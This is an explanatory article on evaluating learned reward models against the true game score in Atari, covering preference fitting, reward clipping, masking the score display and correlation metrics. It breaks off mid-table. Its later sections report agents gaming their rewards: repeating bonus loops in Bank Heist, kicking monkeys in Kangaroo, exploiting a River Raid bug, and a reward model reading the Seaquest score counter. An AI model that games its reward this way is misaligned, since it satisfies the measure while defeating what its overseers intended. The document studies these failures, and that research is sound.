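# Comparing Learned Rewards with the True Game Score in Atari

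## Why games with a built-in score are used to test learned rewards

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods for giving a computer a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare, rate or demonstrate behaviour, and a model, usually a neural network, learns from this feedback to assign a number to each moment of behaviour. This model is called the learned reward, or reward model. A second program then practises until it collects as much of the learned reward as it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) motivates the approach with household jobs, such as a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A formula for success would have to work on the robot's sensor readings, and the simple formulas engineers can write often produce behaviour that scores well without being what the person wanted.

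The lack of a formula also makes the result hard to check. A researcher could test a learned reward by comparing it with the correct one, but anyone who had the correct one would not have needed to learn it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) raises this objection against methods that measure a learned reward's distance from a known standard. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such method and concedes that the comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

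Atari games are useful for testing learned rewards because each game keeps its own score. The experimenter hides the score from the learning system, collects judgements and trains the system on them, then grades the result using the score as the true reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a short program can also read the score and answer comparisons in a human's place. These synthetic labels cost almost nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times.

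Researchers who work on language models need a substitute for a built-in score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains one large reward model on an existing preference dataset, freezes it, and uses its judgments as the "gold" standard for other models. This gold model is itself a learned reward, so it keeps any errors it picked up in training. An Atari score, by contrast, comes from the game's own code and does not depend on the preference data.

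### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action. In Atari, the observation is the last few screens, and the action is a joystick movement or a button press. The agent ordinarily also receives a reward at each step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. An episode runs from the reset of the game to its end, which is often the loss of the last life. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent is usually measured by its score for one episode, which is the plain sum of the rewards in that episode.

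Agents usually train on a slightly different quantity, the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts as $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37 of a point. Their agents made 15 decisions per second of play, so 100 steps is a little under seven seconds. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally get higher undiscounted scores when they train on the discounted sum, which favors scoring sooner. Even an agent that trains on the true reward therefore optimizes something slightly different from the undiscounted score researchers use to evaluate it.

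### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this work uses the software introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a program can play in place of a person. The program sends one of 18 joystick actions and receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels. A separate layer of the software reads the accumulated score, detects the end of the game, and supplies a reward at each step, typically the change in score since the previous frame. Because this reward is separate from the screen image, an experimenter can test learned rewards by hiding the game's reward from the agent while still recording it. The points also appear on the screen, so they need to be covered up.

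Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems that were varied, interesting enough to represent problems met in practice, and made by someone other than the experimenter, who might design tasks to suit a favourite method. The Atari console had more than 500 original games, and the first benchmark covered 55 of them. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) add in *Atari-5* that the games include sport, shooting, maze and action games, and that they were designed for people. Each game therefore has a human solution, and human scores give a sense of what a good score is.

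The emulator's speed mattered as much as the variety of games. The console drew 60 frames a second, while the emulator could run up to 6,000. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents for 50 million steps of four frames each, which would take over five weeks at the console's pace and about nine hours at the emulator's top speed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Atari games were chosen because they were hard enough to test perception, control and delayed reward, yet needed little enough computation to simulate for millions of steps.

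By March 2022 the environment had 2,295 citations, by Aitchison and colleagues' count, against 1,275 for four rival benchmarks combined. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Their own rewrite of the games for graphics processors runs at a million steps per second or more, while the fastest conventional version they tested peaked at 360,000. They also warn that agents often get high scores through shortcuts, relying on particular visual cues, and can fail completely when the game is made easier. The score is therefore a less exact measure of skill than of points. An exact record of points is what matters for testing a learned reward, as long as nobody takes a high score as proof that the agent understands the game.

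### Learning a reward from comparisons

The best-known method for learning a reward in these games, which Christiano and colleagues introduced to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, runs three processes in parallel.

The agent plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the learned reward. Meanwhile, the system cuts clips from the agent's play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. A third process fits the reward model to all the answers so far and passes the updated model back to the agent. The system collects answers throughout training because the agent's play changes, and a reward model fitted only to early, clumsy play can go badly wrong later, as one did on Pong.

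Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because these were more consistent than absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks they studied alongside Atari. In the Atari games, fitting the model to each clip's true total score instead of comparisons worked better on some games and worse on others. They compromised on clip length because longer clips give more information per answer but less per frame watched, while people shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on.

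The fitting step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The one they used is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and add it up over each clip, giving totals $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A} + e^{\hat R_B}}.$$

Chess ratings work the same way. The prediction of how often one player beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings.

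Suppose a half-trained reward model gives clip A of Pong a total reward of 1.2 and clip B a total of 0.2. Then $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $3.32 / 4.54$, about 0.73. Training compares this prediction with the person's answer using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person picks B, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.81. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss over all the pairs. If the person chose A, this pushes A's total up and B's down, and the push is stronger when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

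The preference labels don't identify which moment in a clip made people prefer it. If people prefer clip A because it contains a won point, its total predicted reward has to rise, but the increase could go to any of the 25 steps. The model learns which steps to reward over thousands of pairs, as some screens keep appearing in the clips that people prefer.

Among several adjustments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a random click. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. It also caps the loss from any single answer at about 3.0, which limits how much one mistaken click on an obvious pair can distort the model. They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, averaged their outputs, and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

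### Why the scale and offset stay open

Comparisons leave some properties of the reward undetermined, such as its offset. Adding 0.1 to the learned reward at every step raises the total for each of two 25-step clips by 2.5, so the gap between them and every predicted probability stay the same. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can distinguish the original reward from the shifted one.

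The two rewards may still favor different policies when they differ by a constant at each step and episodes vary in length, a case that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) works through. For example, if one policy wins a single point in 50 steps and another wins nothing in 200, the first is better by 1 to 0. Adding 0.1 per step makes the second better, by 20 to 6. Christiano and colleagues largely avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, which made the game one endless stretch of play, so a constant added the same amount to every policy's return. They gave a different reason for doing this, which was that the end of an episode gives away information about the task.

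The scale of the rewards does affect the Bradley-Terry prediction. Doubling every reward in the Pong example widens the gap between the clips from 1 to 2 and raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward clip from 0.73 to 0.88. But the learned scale combines how reliably the labeller chooses with how much the clips differ in value. A careful labeller and a careless one could therefore judge by the same points and still produce learned rewards of different sizes.

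*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if labellers err exactly as the formula predicts, with a known error rate, then unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward for everything that can happen in the game, including its scale and offset. Labellers who never err provide less information, because their comparisons reveal only an order, and any positive multiple of the reward fits equally well. Synthetic labels come from a labeller that never errs, so a model that already ranks every pair correctly can lower its loss further by scaling up all its rewards, and the final scale depends on the training settings.

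Researchers treat the average and scale of a learned reward as arbitrary and set both by hand. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and, for Atari, rescaled it to a standard deviation of 0.05. Ibarz and colleagues used the same standard deviation and note that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the reward's scale. The learned reward therefore need not match the game's points in raw value. Ibarz and colleagues count the two as perfectly aligned if multiplying the learned reward by one constant and adding another gives the game's points.

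### The 2017 experiments on seven games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm first played the game for five minutes, then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. They gave 5,500 answers for each game, which took roughly five hours. The clips they judged cover at most 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million steps each agent trained on. For comparison, the team trained some agents on synthetic labels and others directly on the true score, then plotted the true score of every agent.

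The paper gives inconsistent numbers of synthetic labels for the Atari runs. Its description of the runs lists 350, 700 and 1,400, the same figures as for the robot tasks, but its results refer to 3,300 and 5,500.

With synthetic labels, the agents on Beam Rider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained on the true score, even with 3,300 labels. On Seaquest and Q*bert they got near that level more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached that level, but they still improved a good deal. The Space Invaders agent often cleared the first level, and the Breakout agent reached 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

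On most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. They often matched a synthetic set 40 percent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work may explain this. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), lists both Q*bert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all". The human curves come from a single run per game, while the others average three runs, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference.

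In Enduro, a driving game in which the player earns points by overtaking, the agent trained on the learned reward finished with a higher score than the agent trained on the true score. The standard algorithm learned poorly from the true score because an agent that steers at random hardly ever passes a car, so it rarely receives a reward. The contractors tended to favour any clip in which the agent was making progress towards the cars ahead, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

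The team then used the method to train an agent to drive level with other cars in Enduro, a goal the game does not score. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly even with them for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted this. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, cites this as evidence that feedback need not follow the game's own reward. People want reward learning for tasks like this, but without a game score to measure success, the team could only publish videos and describe what the agent did.

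### Agreement and performance

The Atari curves in the 2017 paper show how many points an agent earned after training on a learned reward, but not whether the learned reward and the score rank play the same way. To test that, an experimenter can add up both rewards over the same stretches of recorded play and compare the totals, which requires no training.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguish learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and they consider it an advantage of reward models that researchers can examine the two separately. This is useful in Enduro, where the agent trained on the true score played badly even though its reward matched the score by definition. An agent trained on human comparisons played better, with a learned reward that rewarded approaching other cars, which earns no points in the game.

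A low score after training is hard to interpret by itself. Ibarz and colleagues point out that even with synthetic labels, the reward model may have failed to fit the labels, or the agent may have failed to maximise a good reward. With human labels, people may also have made mistakes or judged play by different standards from the game's score.

High scores can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and an evaluator who watches only the agent finds nothing wrong. If something blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

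Training the agent and reward model together, as was done in 2017, creates a further complication. The agent that earns the final score has learned from a series of reward models, each correcting the last, and the final model alone may not be able to train a new agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found such failures in small tabular problems and simulated control tasks, and argued that evaluators should retrain agents from scratch more often. Many papers still report only performance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, presents a method that infers a reward from an expert's recorded play, and evaluates the resulting policy on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders by raw game return.

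## Choosing the true score and hiding it from the learner

Many Atari agents train on a modified version of the game's score. An experimenter comparing a learned reward with "the true score" has to choose a version in advance, because the same two gameplay clips can rank in opposite orders under different versions.

### Raw points or clipped points

Reward sizes vary enormously between games. A won rally in Pong brings 1 point, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016). Larger rewards cause larger changes to the agent's network, so training settings that suit one game fail on the other. DQN, the 2015 agent that learned a wide range of Atari games with one set of settings, addressed this with reward clipping, which replaced any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. Because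 Atari points are whole numbers, clipping preserves only the sign of each reward.

Clipping rewards changes the agent's goal. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that when every reward is positive, a clipped agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of the points each event is worth. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100 both become 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped agent with one that learned from raw rewards through Pop-Art, a method that keeps rescaling the learning targets to a standard size. The clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher.

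Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. A perfect game gives 300 points at once, which clipping cuts to 1, so the agent received more reward by knocking the pins down one at a time.

Clipping does not always lower the raw score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went for the valuable mothership and moved quickly to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more points in the long run. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes clipping's good results to the design of the games, many of which happen to suit a player who collects rewards of any size.

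The choice between raw and clipped rewards also affects the labels, though not in Pong, where the two are identical. Suppose the agent eats five dots in one clip of Ms. Pac-Man and one cherry in another. A labelling program that uses raw points ranks the cherry clip higher, by 100 to 50, while one that uses clipped rewards ranks the dots clip higher, by 5 to 1. A reward model that had learned the clipped labels perfectly would therefore rank this pair differently from the raw score, without being wrong about the labels. This is a practical concern because Christiano and colleagues clipped rewards in their Atari runs. The safest course is to measure agreement against whichever version produced the labels and to report raw points as well.

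Labels based on raw points also lose much of the information about the size of rewards. Ibarz and colleagues observe that the label is the same whether a 10-point clip loses to an 11-point clip or a 100-point clip. To learn how much the rewards differ, the model needs other pairs that link them, such as one in which a single 100-point event beats five 10-point events, but such pairs may be rare.

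Later agents mostly learned from raw rewards by compressing their estimates of future return. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used the function

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Leaving out the last term, $h$ turns 10 into 2.3, 100 into 9.0 and 1,600 into 39. Larger values stay larger, but the network no longer has to produce numbers of wildly different sizes. By 2021 this had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

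### Discounting, time limits and a counter that rolls over

Discounting affects the score of a whole episode much more than the score of a clip. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point on the last step of a 25-step clip counts for 0.79 of a point, and a point 1,000 steps into a game counts for about 0.00004. The Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which amounts to assuming that the labeller is indifferent to when things happen in it. The undiscounted sum is therefore the natural standard for clips as well as whole games, though the discounted sum still helps explain an agent's behaviour.

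An episode's score also depends on how long the experimenter lets the game run. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a trained agent never dies in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. They raised the limit to 100 hours and stopped any game that went five minutes without a reward.

Toromanoff and colleagues also found a fault in the score. When the total in Asterix reaches a million, the emulator sends a reward of −1,000,000 and the count restarts from zero. An agent that played almost perfectly could therefore finish with a score that looked like the result of random play. The same happens in Video Pinball and Defender. A few such values could badly distort a correlation, so they advise researchers to check for rewards below −1,000, which never occur legitimately in any of their 61 games, and ignore them.

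### Covering the score on the screen

Atari games show the score on screen, so a reward model can learn to respond to the score display instead of the play. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* reports a model that did this. The researchers trained reward models on expert play with the score visible, using the game's own rewards as targets. They then blurred one region of the screen at a time to find where blurring changed the model's output most. This was usually the ball in Breakout, but the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game.

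The difference came from timing. Seaquest updates its counter on the same step as the reward, so any change in those pixels reveals the reward, even to a network that cannot read digits. Breakout updates the counter one step later, which is too late to help the network predict that reward.

When the researchers removed the score counter, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. An agent trained on the Seaquest model's output got a return of 540 without the counter and 712 with it. This drop is weak evidence that the reward model had become useless, because the return of an agent trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934. The researchers recommend removing the score display from any Atari test of reward learning. A high correlation with the true score would be poor evidence that a model had learned to judge play if its input included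 the counter.

Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven of their games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) learned rewards from ranked recordings of play. It hid the score and remaining lives in every game, as well as the diver count and oxygen meter in Seaquest. The displays other than the score don't show points, but they can reveal how well a game is going. However, covering the oxygen meter hides information that a Seaquest player needs in order to decide when to surface.

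The score also has to be masked in the same way in every source of frames. Ibarz and colleagues gave their agent recordings of an expert's games to imitate, alongside the learned reward. When their masking treated the recordings slightly differently from the agent's own frames, scores fell to zero in the games that relied heavily on demonstrations. They noticed the problem by accident and attributed it to the agent's extreme sensitivity to small differences between the recordings and its own experience. They tried to make the agent more robust with added noise and stronger regularisation, but every attempt significantly hurt performance. A researcher who saw only the zeros could easily have blamed the reward model. Comparing masked frames from the two sources before training would catch this kind of error.

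### Removing lives and episode ends

The Atari software also signals when the player loses a life and when the game ends. An agent can learn from these signals even if its reward is useless. For example, if losing a life ends the episode, a reward model that has learned nothing and outputs 0.1 on every step can still teach the agent to stay alive, because longer episodes give more total reward. In many games, staying alive also earns points.

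*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes two tasks for detecting a built-in bias towards long episodes. Every step gives a reward of +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, and the agent can choose to end the episode early. A method with this bias does well on the first task and badly on the second, whatever it has learned about the reward.

The life signal is a strong hint in practice. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that treating a lost life as the end of an episode made Breakout scores rise much faster. The practice is disputed even in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent sees the true reward. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game ends, partly because a life counter is game-specific information. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for reinforcement learning research, reports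 that the practice helps in some of the simpler games but hinders agents in others, because they cannot learn what really happens after they lose a life.

Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both hid the two signals from the agent. (The 2017 paper also lists ending an episode when a life is lost among its standard Atari settings, and does not reconcile this with hiding the signals.) So that losing still counted against the agent, both teams had the labelling program apply a penalty at the end of a game, except in Pong. Their synthetic labels therefore did not follow the score exactly, because the penalty lowered the labelled value of clips containing the end of a game without changing the score on the screen. An experimenter can handle this by applying the same penalty to the true score, or by reporting clips with endings separately.

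Removing episode ends hurt the agent's performance in Seaquest. The submarine runs out of air unless it surfaces, and the agent did not learn to surface in any version of the experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. They explain that the penalty for ending a game was small, and an agent that stayed down more than made up for it by spending the extra time shooting enemies. With human demonstrations and the full set of synthetic labels, the agent scored about 500 points. The same algorithm scored 12,400 when it trained on the true reward, and the human demonstrations averaged 74,374.

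Missing episode ends explain only part of the gap. The comparisons also failed to capture how many more points the game awards for surfacing with all the divers than for shooting enemies. And the agent with the true reward received it at every step, while the labels covered less than 1 percent of the experience of the agent with the learned reward.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* recommends that researchers who alter episode endings explain how the change affects which policies are best. In Seaquest, such a change seems to have made drowning better than surfacing. The paper also warns against simply dropping from the training data clips that end early. Removing such clips from a set of human preferences made the rewards learned with the summed-reward formula severely worse.

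### Synthetic labels and fitting errors

Synthetic labels remove the human labeler from the experiment. If the learned reward still disagrees with the score after the experimenter has allowed for clipping and penalties, the model has failed to recover the score from the labels.

Ibarz and colleagues checked each model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest possible loss. The loss on a tie is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however good the model is, so games with many ties have a high minimum loss. The loss came fairly close to the minimum in Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but was 50 to 100 percent above it in Hero, Q*bert and Seaquest.

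Enduro appeared to have the worst fit to the labels, at more than four times the minimum, yet its learned reward correlated highly with the score. Points arrive almost continuously in Enduro, so two very similar clips often differ by a single point, and the labelling program still marks one as better. The model got many of these close comparisons wrong but learned the events that mattered, such as crashes. A poor fit to the labels is therefore a reason to examine the learned reward more closely, but it doesn't prove that the reward is bad.

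A program can also imitate human faults. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, created 100 scripted annotators for simulated robot tasks. Each had its own degree of randomness, up to a 20 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, and a threshold below which it called two clips equal. Each also weighted the end of a clip more than the beginning. For the most short-sighted annotators, an event ten steps before the end counted for about a tenth of its value. All the answers still came from the true reward, so the researchers could grade the results exactly and control how bad the labels were. The same approach would work in Atari.

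### Human mistakes and human aims

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the error rate in their human-labelled runs at 5 to 10 percent, or 340 to 680 wrong answers in a run with the full 6,800 labels. In their reward model, they kept the 2017 assumption that one answer in ten is a random click. Half of random clicks land on the right clip, so this assumption covers an error rate of only 5 percent.

To see how much labeling mistakes mattered, the team added errors to synthetic labels at several rates. At the rates they had seen in people, performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips are ties and only a few labels help show what earns points. That probably makes each wrong label more harmful.

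Some of the labeller's disagreement with the score was deliberate. In Montezuma's Revenge, dying doesn't reduce the score, but the labeller punished deaths anyway, and the agent became passive. In the games that needed the most exploration, the labeller also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be heading in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller valued hitting the ball above scoring points. The agent could then benefit from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

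The instructions may have contributed, because a careful labeller who followed them would sometimes contradict the score. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a written guide, and Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed theirs in the same way, to judge only what they could see in the clip. The guide calls shooting an enemy ship "good", getting shot "very bad", and any clip that shows a death definitely bad. For Breakout, it mentions hitting the ball before breaking blocks.

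Rewarding something other than the score can also help. It helped in Enduro in the 2017 experiments, where people rewarded progress towards the cars ahead. In Beam Rider, human labels beat synthetic ones in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who suspect that the labeller was also rewarding useful intermediate steps. Whether such rewards help or harm may depend on whether the agent can keep collecting them without ever scoring. An agent can return the ball in Pong indefinitely, but one that keeps closing in on a car in Enduro will usually pass it.

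An experimenter can separate these causes to some extent by running the same set-up three times with different labels. The first run uses accurate synthetic labels and measures the fitting error. The second uses synthetic labels with a realistic share of mistakes and measures how much random mistakes add to that error. The third uses human labels. If it produces a much larger gap than the other two, the most likely explanation is that the person was judging by a different standard.

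### When the person wants something the score does not count

Christiano and colleagues chose a standard other than the game score when they taught an agent to drive level with other cars in Enduro. For this "even mode", they told labellers to prefer clips in which the agent neither passed other cars nor got passed. If one clip shows the agent overtaking three cars and another shows it staying beside one, the labeller prefers the second, even though the first earns a higher score. A reward model that had learned the task perfectly would have a low or even negative correlation with the score on such clips.

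A model that had learned nothing could also have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't show whether the model learned the requested behavior. The experimenter needs a measure that matches the request. One option is to withhold some of the same person's comparisons from training and test whether the model predicts them. Another is to write a program that measures the requested behavior directly by counting how long the agent stays beside another car.

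High agreement can mislead in the same way, because two different goals can lead to similar play. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on River Raid, a game in which the player flies a plane along a river and destroys enemies. They rewarded the agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, then evaluated them by the game's score. Agents with larger networks generally shot less, but they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The score therefore rose with the reward, even though the reward discouraged shooting, one of the main ways to earn points. Some agents also earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

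### When the score itself is a poor standard

Toromanoff and colleagues found several games in which an agent can keep earning points in a loop, without doing what a human player would call playing the game. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Their five-minute rule cannot stop these loops, because the agent keeps receiving rewards.

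Kangaroo is the clearest case of a score that doesn't match the game's purpose. According to its documentation, a mother kangaroo has to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and kick monkeys for points, and calls the score an ill-defined reward.

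Pan and colleagues also classify the loops in Kangaroo, Bank Heist and Elevator Action as reward hacking. Toromanoff and colleagues call them sub-optimal policies, since the Bank Heist agent failed to reach a good score even in the game's own scoring. They attribute the Kangaroo agent's failure to leave the first level to poor exploration, which clipping may have made worse. By their account, the loops result at least partly from the agent's limitations, and a better agent might leave the loop to score more points.

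An invented example shows how much the training settings matter. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point every 50 steps by repeating a loop, or take 300 steps to reach the joey, which earns 10 points and leads to a new level with a similar loop. The table gives the discounted return of each plan.

| Plan | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the loop | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Reach the joey, then loop (reward clipped to 1) | 0.1 | 15.2 |
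| Reach the joey, then loop (full 10 points) | 0.6 | 21.9 |

Only the agent that sees the full reward and uses the longer horizon does better by rescuing the joey. The rescue also earns a higher undiscounted raw score, provided the game runs long enough. An experimenter who finds an agent in a loop should therefore check whether the loop actually earns a higher raw score before concluding that the score is flawed.

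A person comparing clips of Kangaroo might well prefer one in which the mother climbs a ladder for no points to one in which she punches a monkey for points. A reward model trained on that preference would rank short clips differently from the score, and it might still produce an agent that finishes the level. The difference is an error if the experiment tests whether the model can recover a known reward. But if the aim is to capture what people want, the score is the wrong standard for those clips, and the experimenter should also record a measure closer to the game's purpose, such as the highest floor the agent reached.

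A replacement standard needs the same scrutiny. For the game Kangaroo, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a reward based on the distance between mother and joey. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) divides the game into four skills, such as climbing and collecting fruit, with separate reward functions written by the language model GPT-4o. The climbing function gives 0.1 for each step on which the kangaroo moves up and subtracts nothing when she moves down. An agent trained on that function alone could earn reward indefinitely by going up and down the same ladder.

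## Measuring agreement between learned and true returns

To measure how well a learned reward agrees with the true score, an experimenter records trajectories along with the game's reward at every step, then runs the reward model on the same screens, with the same parts hidden as in training. Summing each reward over the same stretch of play gives a true return and a learned return. Each stretch becomes one point on a scatterplot, with the true return on the horizontal axis and the learned return on the vertical axis. A correlation coefficient summarises how closely the two agree.

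Ibarz and colleagues drew such plots for all nine of their games using fixed-length stretches of play, while Brown and colleagues plotted whole episodes. The plot is worth drawing even if only the coefficient is published, because very different patterns of dots can give the same coefficient.

### Reading the scatterplot

Human comparisons mostly don't determine the scale and offset of a learned reward, so any rising straight line is a perfect match, not just the diagonal. For example, if the learned return always equals 0.02 times the true return plus 3, the learned reward ranks every pair of stretches correctly and gets the relative size of every gap right. The offset does no harm when the stretches are equally long, but over whole episodes of different lengths it can weaken a good match or make a poor one look better.

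A rising curve means the learned reward gets the order right but the sizes of the gaps wrong. A flat band means it doesn't respond to the score. In games where points are rare, many dots stack up in a column above a true return of zero. The height of that column shows how much the learned reward varies when the agent scores nothing. This variation could be noise, or it could reflect a labeller's preference for some kinds of scoreless play.

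Many published plots rescale the learned returns to the range of the true scores, so that a perfect match falls on the diagonal. This makes the plot easier to read but hides errors of scale. Suppose three clips earn 0, 5 and 10 points. One model gives them learned returns of 0, 2.5 and 5, and another gives them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. After rescaling, the two plots are identical. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, though, the first model predicts that a labeller will choose the 10-point clip over the 0-point clip 99 percent of the time, while the second predicts 50.5 percent.

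Normalising the learned reward before training removes this difference, but the scale matters again if the agent also receives another reward. In their simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues divided each reward network's output by its standard deviation, then added a fixed penalty for effort. The scale of the learned reward therefore determined how much the penalty counted. Showing the raw learned returns on the axis and reporting the slope of the best-fitting line keeps the information about scale.

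### Correlation coefficients and pairwise accuracy

Write $x_i$ for the true return of stretch $i$ and $y_i$ for its learned return, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The Pearson correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The correlation between learned and true returns ranges from −1 to 1. It equals 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line in a plot of one return against the other. Adding a constant to either return, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the correlation.

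The Spearman correlation replaces each return with its rank, from lowest to highest, and applies the same formula to the ranks. It equals 1 whenever both rewards rank the stretches in the same order, even if the dots follow a curve.

Kendall's correlation looks at every possible pair of stretches. A pair is concordant if both rewards favour the same stretch and discordant if they favour different ones. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ stretches, and no ties,

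$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Pairwise preference accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward orders correctly, $C/(C+D)$. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent and a $\tau$ of zero. Accuracy is also the measure closest to how the reward model learned, because its training data consisted of pairs.

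An invented example with six games shows how far these measures can diverge.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Learned return | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Rank of learned return | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

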